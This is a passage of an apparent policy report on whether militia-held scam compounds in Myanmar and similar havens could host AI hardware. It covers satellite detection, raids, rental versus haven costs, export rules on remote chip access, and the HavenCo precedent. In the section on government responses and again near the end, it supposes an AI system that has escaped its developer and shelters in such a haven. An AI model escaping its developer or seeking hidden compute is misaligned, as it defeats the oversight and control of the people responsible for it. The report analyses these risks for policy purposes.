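Outsiders have followed the compounds from orbit for years. Justice For Myanmar used satellite measurements of light at night to compare several compounds between early 2019 and mid-2024:

- At KK Park, the light increased rapidly from mid-2022. In Hpa-an, the capital of Karen State, it fell slightly in recent years.
- At Shwe Kokko's main development, it rose steadily from 2019, and the 2023 power cut had little apparent effect.
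- At Yulong Bay Park, it rose steadily until 2022, then climbed quickly at a new site to the north that seems to have opened in 2024.
- At Huanya, a smaller compound, it rose from 2022 to 2024.

The group also found that the main scam sites became brighter while residential areas became darker.

Night light is a good sign of activity but a poor measure of computing, because it comes from street lamps, signs and windows. A windowless hall full of accelerators would add almost none. The figures for Shwe Kokko also show that a place can stay bright after losing its grid connection, so the light doesn't reveal how much electricity a site uses or where that electricity comes from. An analyst couldn't find chips with this record, but could use it to choose which places to examine more closely.

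Ordinary satellite photographs show more, including new buildings. Justice For Myanmar counted more than 20 new structures at KK Park between February and December 2024. It also found two new sites at Minletpan, south of Myawaddy, where large office-style blocks went up within months among villages and farmland. A new industrial building in such a place would probably be noticed within a year, even if nobody knew what it was for.

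Other havens may get less attention. Activists and journalists study Myawaddy because the people who run its compounds hold trafficking victims and steal from people around the world. An AI site in South Sudan or eastern Libya that harmed nobody nearby would give them much less reason to look.

### Known sites that kept running

Being found did little harm to the compounds. In C4ADS's satellite images, 14 of 21 compounds grew in 2025, even though Thailand cut off their power and fuel that year and Chinese officials came to the Thai border town of Mae Sot to look at compounds across the river. Britain sanctioned the militia's leader in 2023, and the European Union did so in 2024. In May 2024, he announced that all foreigners doing "online business" in Myawaddy must leave by October, but Justice For Myanmar found no significant exodus when the deadline passed.

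The compounds kept operating mainly because the people able to close them were making money from them. The United States Institute of Peace estimated that Shwe Kokko alone made $192 million a year in profit, split equally between Myanmar's army and the militia. Thailand could cut off supplies, but its police had no authority across the river.

Even a raid did less damage than it seemed to. Myanmar's army entered KK Park in October 2025, and by mid-December officials said they had demolished 413 buildings. Myanmar Witness analysed the first wave of demolition, which the government described as complete, and found 31 structures flattened and at least 78 partly damaged. Many still had intact roofs and floors, so an owner could repair them. Workers told Kinetz that some companies had simply moved. One took dozens of staff and their computers and Wi-Fi equipment to Huanya to restart its fraud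 as quickly as possible. Jason Tower, who studies organised crime in the region, said there was "no real political will to crack down".

The operator of a large AI site would find it harder to recover from a raid. A thousand H100s in eight-chip servers weigh about 16 tonnes and would cost around $50 million on the grey market, and the operator would also have to replace the chillers and generators. An operator with a single server would lose much less and could move almost as easily as the fraud companies did.

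Some crackdowns have worked when someone with troops nearby wanted the site closed. In late 2023, the authorities in Myanmar's Wa State, near China, began acting against scam operations, and soon afterwards a militia that protected such operations in neighbouring Kokang lost its territory. China had pressed for action because the gangs were targeting its citizens, and tens of thousands of Chinese nationals were detained and sent home. According to Justice For Myanmar, the operations that remained in the north were more scattered, and many groups moved elsewhere, including to Myawaddy. In November 2025, the Karen National Union, a rebel group that opposes the army, stormed a compound called Shunda Park and gave the Thai authorities 604 phones, along with computers and other evidence.

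### What governments might do about AI

Governments might try much harder to stop AI than they have to stop fraud. Fraud takes money from individuals in many countries, and no single government bears most of the loss. A hall that seemed to be training a dangerous model, or sheltering an AI that had escaped its developer, could alarm several powerful states, and they have stronger tools than Thailand used. They could put pressure on Myanmar's army and its trading partners, attack the computers remotely or, in an extreme case, bomb the site. Israel bombed nuclear reactors under construction in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. But in 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at a medicine factory in Sudan that it linked to chemical weapons, and the evidence later looked weak. A server hall would be just as hard to identify from outside, and in a scam compound, trafficked workers would be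 living next door. A strike is most plausible against a site with 10,000 chips or more, which would be easier to find and more worrying. Destroying a container that runs a published model would achieve very little, because anyone with the hardware could download the same model.

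## Renting computers anonymously instead of building

A syndicate that rents an AI server in another country doesn't have to smuggle, power or guard any hardware, and a raid on its compound would not reach the server. Whether anyone would pay to host servers in an ungoverned territory therefore depends on how much renting costs and how often rental companies turn customers away.

### What an H100 costs by the hour

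The hourly price of renting an H100 varies about sixfold between sellers. In June 2026, the specialised cloud companies Hyperstack and Vultr charged about $1.90 and $2.30, while Amazon charged $6.88, Google $10.98 and Microsoft $12.29, according to GPUPriceBook's *Cheapest H100 rental in 2026* (2026). The large clouds rent H100s only as whole servers, and their prices include ordinary processors, memory and support. For Vast.ai, a marketplace where owners rent out their own machines, GPUPriceBook's *NVIDIA H100 SXM rental price per hour* (2026) gives a median of $1.93, or about half that if the customer lets the owner interrupt the job.

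Amazon charges less for time that customers pay for in advance, about $5.97 an hour according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025).

A machine with a listed price may not be available to rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that capacity without a long commitment had sold out in early 2026, and that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March. That contract price is the fairest to compare with the cost of owning, since both are long commitments.

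### A year of renting against a year in a haven

The table compares renting with buying H100s on the grey market and running them on diesel in a militia's territory. It assumes that:

- the chips cost $50,000 each with their servers, last four years and are then worth nothing
- spare parts add a tenth to the cost of the hardware
- each chip needs 1.4 kW, and diesel power costs 30 cents per kWh
- generators and cooling cost $40,000 for one server, and $8 million for the larger site, including its building and network, also spread over four years
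- one server takes a quarter of a $60,000 technician's time and a $3,000 data link, while the larger site spends $1 million a year on staff and links
- protection costs $20,000 a year for the server and $2 million for the larger site

The last assumption is a guess, because militias don't publish their rates.

| Cost per year | 8 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $100,000 | $12.5 million |
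| Spare parts | $10,000 | $1.3 million |
| Diesel power | $29,000 | $3.7 million |
| Generators, cooling, building, network | $10,000 | $2.0 million |
| Staff and data link | $18,000 | $1.0 million |
| Protection | $20,000 | $2.0 million |
| **Total in a haven** | **$187,000** | **$22.5 million** |
| Rented at $1.93 an hour | $135,000 | $16.9 million, if available |
| Rented at $2.35 an hour | $165,000 | $20.6 million |
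| Rented at $5.97 an hour | $418,000 | $52.3 million |

A one-year contract is about a tenth cheaper than the haven at both sizes, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in the assumptions. Even if protection were free, the haven would only match the contract's price. The haven costs less than Amazon's prepaid price if the machines are busy more than about 45% of the year.

The larger difference is how much the customer can lose. A renter who stops after a year has spent $165,000 on the server, while an owner who has to abandon everything after a year has spent about $547,000, or $70 million at the larger site.

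The grey-market price may also be too low. Fluence's *NVIDIA H100 Deep Dive* puts the ordinary price of an eight-chip system at $400,000 or more, and a buyer who needs a smuggler probably pays extra. Each additional $100,000 in the price of a server adds $27,500 to its yearly cost. Newer chips can cost a restricted buyer far more. The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts* relays a Bloomberg report on documents that valued 32 rented B300 servers in China at 13.5 million yuan each (about $2 million), roughly 350% above the American price. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*).

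Renting 1,000 H100s quietly is harder than renting one server, which a customer can order on a website. A $20 million contract usually involves a salesperson, a credit check and lawyers on both sides.

### What the law requires rental companies to check

For a small order, a rental company may ask for little more than an email address and a payment method. Large clouds often limit how many accelerators a new account can use until staff approve more. American sanctions on the Karen National Army apply to orders of any size, but they don't specify how a company should verify a customer's identity.

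In January 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify their customers' identities. By September 2026 the proposal was "effectively dead", according to *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026). The Cloud Security Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in June, is weaker because it would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

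For a long time, export law mostly did not restrict renting, because it controls the shipment of chips, and no chip is shipped to a person in Beijing who uses one in Malaysia. As late as July 2026, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) advised that the rules did not generally stop data centers from selling computing to customers who could not legally import the hardware.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS the power to restrict such rentals. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but the Senate had not by mid-November. According to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the Senate's version covers customers from China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It would not cover a company in Myanmar or Libya.

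On 19 November 2026, without waiting for Congress, BIS put into force a rule that requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data center if the supplier knows that the data center gives a company from a restricted country computing with a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. TPP is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) equates the threshold to 758 H100s, or slightly more than 1 MW.

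The restricted countries include China, Myanmar, Cambodia, Libya, Somalia, South Sudan, Yemen and Haiti, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Georgia and Moldova are not on the list, so the rule does not obviously cover a company in Abkhazia or Transnistria. The rule also covers subsidiaries elsewhere whose ultimate parent is in a restricted country, and middlemen who train or provide models for such companies.

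The rule makes chip sellers responsible for the data center's customer checks. A seller should obtain records of those checks, including who owns the customers. If the data center won't provide them, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a violation. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that a data center needs permission if it starts serving a restricted customer at this scale after the chips are installed. Operators that were doing so before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

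The rule may not survive in its current form. BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to export law, and had supported a bill in Congress that would give it the power to regulate such sales. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has the authority to impose the whole rule. The rule also doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, because their chips were never exported.

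Few other governments have comparable rules. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centers there would have to disclose their accelerator imports and power use. These disclosures would help officials find missing chips, but not learn who was renting the others. China requires many online services to verify their users' real identities. The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates developers and users of AI systems, and does not require cloud companies to identify everyone who rents a server.

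The American threshold implies that customers who might want a haven because they can't rent would need more than 758 H100-equivalents. The largest electrical connection a militia is known to have arranged, Shwe Kokko's 8 MW, could power about 5,600. Most scam compounds would need fewer than 758, since matching the typing of even 5,000 workers would take about 580.

### Restricted buyers who rented abroad

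Chinese companies are the best-documented buyers who could not legally import the chips they wanted, and they rented them openly in countries with working governments. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, and Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models on chips in Southeast Asia. Carnegie notes that such deals were legal under American law at the time. Tencent's chips alone are equivalent to about 34,000 H100s, six times as many as Shwe Kokko's connection could have run.

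IAPS cites an estimate that China could be renting 670,000 H100-equivalents, which would increase its access to advanced AI computing by about 60%. That number of chips is nearly the same as Epoch AI's estimate of how much computing smugglers had moved to China by the end of 2025. Both figures are uncertain, but renting is large enough to rival smuggling as a source of computing.

The new rule has already changed some customers' plans. In November, Moonshot was in talks to rent at least 8,000 chips in Europe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. The week BIS announced the rule, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Nvidia has also said it will stop selling to buyers who rent more than half their chips to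 Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

Nobody has published a figure for how often customer checks fail. The Chinese cases reveal almost nothing about how well a rental company would detect a customer who lied, because the company usually knew who the customer was and had no duty to refuse. Investigations are also slow. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) says the Commerce Department began investigating the cloud company Megaspeed in 2024. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list only in June 2025.

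None of these buyers is known to have looked for chips in a militia's territory. If the rule holds, they can still use Chinese accelerators, seek licences, or pay smugglers to bring chips to China, where they have their own engineers and buildings.

### What scam operations use AI for

Scam operations mostly buy AI as a service. Besides the ChatGPT and Gemini tools that CNA described, AI companies have documented other cases. In February 2025, OpenAI reported closing accounts, apparently run from Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to translate and write messages for romance and investment scams. That August, Anthropic described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that helped scammers write emotionally convincing replies. The bot used several companies' models, and its customers didn't need their own Anthropic accounts.

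The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) found a similar market in deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. In October 2024, it reported that mentions of deepfake products aimed at criminals had risen more than 600% in a few months on the online marketplaces it monitored. Mentions measure advertising, so actual use may have grown more slowly. Chainalysis reported in early 2026 that scam operations linked to AI vendors by cryptocurrency payments each took in about 4.5 times as much as other operations. The vendors' tools may have caused some of that difference, but richer operations can also afford more tools.

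Face-swapping is a partial exception to the pattern of buying services. Programs that change a caller's face during a live video call use models small enough for compounds to run themselves on a desktop computer with a good gaming card. Scammers can also do this work outside a haven. In October 2024, Hong Kong police arrested 27 people who had allegedly used deepfakes in romance scams worth about $46 million, working from an industrial building in the city. But the arrests show why scammers value a militia's protection, wherever their software runs.

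No UN agency or police force has publicly described a compound running a large language model on its own accelerators. Account closures have not obviously pushed anyone to do this, partly because several companies sell access to open-weight models by the token. A syndicate that loses its ChatGPT accounts can switch to one of these services the same day for a few dollars.

### HavenCo's attempt to sell lawless hosting

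The best-documented test of whether customers will pay for hosting outside the law was on Sealand, a wartime anti-aircraft platform in the North Sea, about 12 km off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former army major who ran a pirate radio station, occupied it in 1967 and declared it an independent country. No state recognises it, but an English court decided in 1968 that it had no jurisdiction there. Britain mostly left the Bates family alone, even after extending its territorial waters past the platform in 1987.

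In 2000, American programmers and privacy activists founded HavenCo, which rented space on the platform and offered to keep customers' servers out of reach of any court. It prohibited only spam, child sexual abuse images and attacks on other computers. Newspapers around the world covered the launch, but Ryan Lackey, a founder who had lived on the platform, said in 2003 that HavenCo had attracted only about ten customers, mostly online casinos. He had left in 2002 after falling out with the Bates family. The company's website went offline in 2008.

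No government shut HavenCo down. Law professor James Grimmelmann's history, *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (2012), describes a business with practical problems and little to offer. Equipment and people had to come by boat or helicopter. The supplier of its main data link went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, leaving the platform with a slow satellite connection, and investors lost interest. Casinos could get a licence and a faster connection in places such as Antigua. Most customers lived in ordinary countries, where a court could seize their money or order them to take down a website, wherever the server was.

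The Bates family was also a risk, because no law bound them either. They rejected a plan to stream films from DVDs because they feared provoking Britain, though no Sealand law prohibited the plan. When they and Lackey disagreed about who controlled the company, he had no court to appeal to. A syndicate that put $50 million of accelerators in a valley held by a militia would have no court either, and the militia would be better armed than the Bates family.

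Some parts of the comparison with HavenCo don't hold. HavenCo needed outside customers, while a syndicate could use its own servers. Web hosting was cheap and plentiful in 2000, but rented accelerators sold out in early 2026, so a haven with working chips might find customers because other suppliers had none available. Many more customers also now face legal limits on what they can rent.

Criminals have also paid for hosts that ignore complaints. In 2019, German police raided a hosting company in a former military bunker in Traben-Trarbach, where about 400 servers hosted drug markets and other illegal sites. The company had attracted far more business than HavenCo and had operated for years on German electricity and internet connections. However, its operators went to prison, which a haven is supposed to prevent.

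### Customers who fear being switched off

A rental company can switch off a customer's machines in seconds if it finds fraud, receives a court order or decides to drop the customer. Governments can require it to do so even when the machines are in another country. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, examined 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48% of them by investment value, and 56% of those reported to be for AI. These estimates are rough because the researchers could not identify an operator for about half of the projects. American law could reach many of the machines in these data centers through the companies that run them.

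Customers can also lose a service without having done anything wrong. According to IAPS, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. In response, Anthropic shut off access to both models.

The harm from having a rental account terminated depends on the customer. Someone running an open-weight model loses little, because they can move the model file to another rental company and have it running within a day. A customer with 1,000 chips might wait months for a replacement while capacity is scarce. Termination would most harm a user that every provider was trying to exclude, such as an AI system that had escaped its developer and whose activity governments had taught cloud companies to recognise.

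Owning the server prevents a rental company from switching it off, but the server doesn't have to be in a haven. Many data centers rent out space and power for customers' own machines. Shah and Feldman say this arrangement, called colocation, accounts for more than 90% of public data centers. Operators rarely disclose who their other customers are. An operator can still cut the power, but a single server could also run in an ordinary office, where the owner's main risk is a police search.

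Police can't easily reach a haven, but suppliers can still cut off its power and internet access, as Thailand and SpaceX did to the compounds. The militia could also take the machine. The protection is therefore useful mainly to someone whom authorities in many countries are actively looking for and who is on good terms with the local militia. Price would not deter such a customer. A server in a haven costs about $22,000 a year more than one on a rental contract, and the company at KK Park took in that much roughly every four hours.
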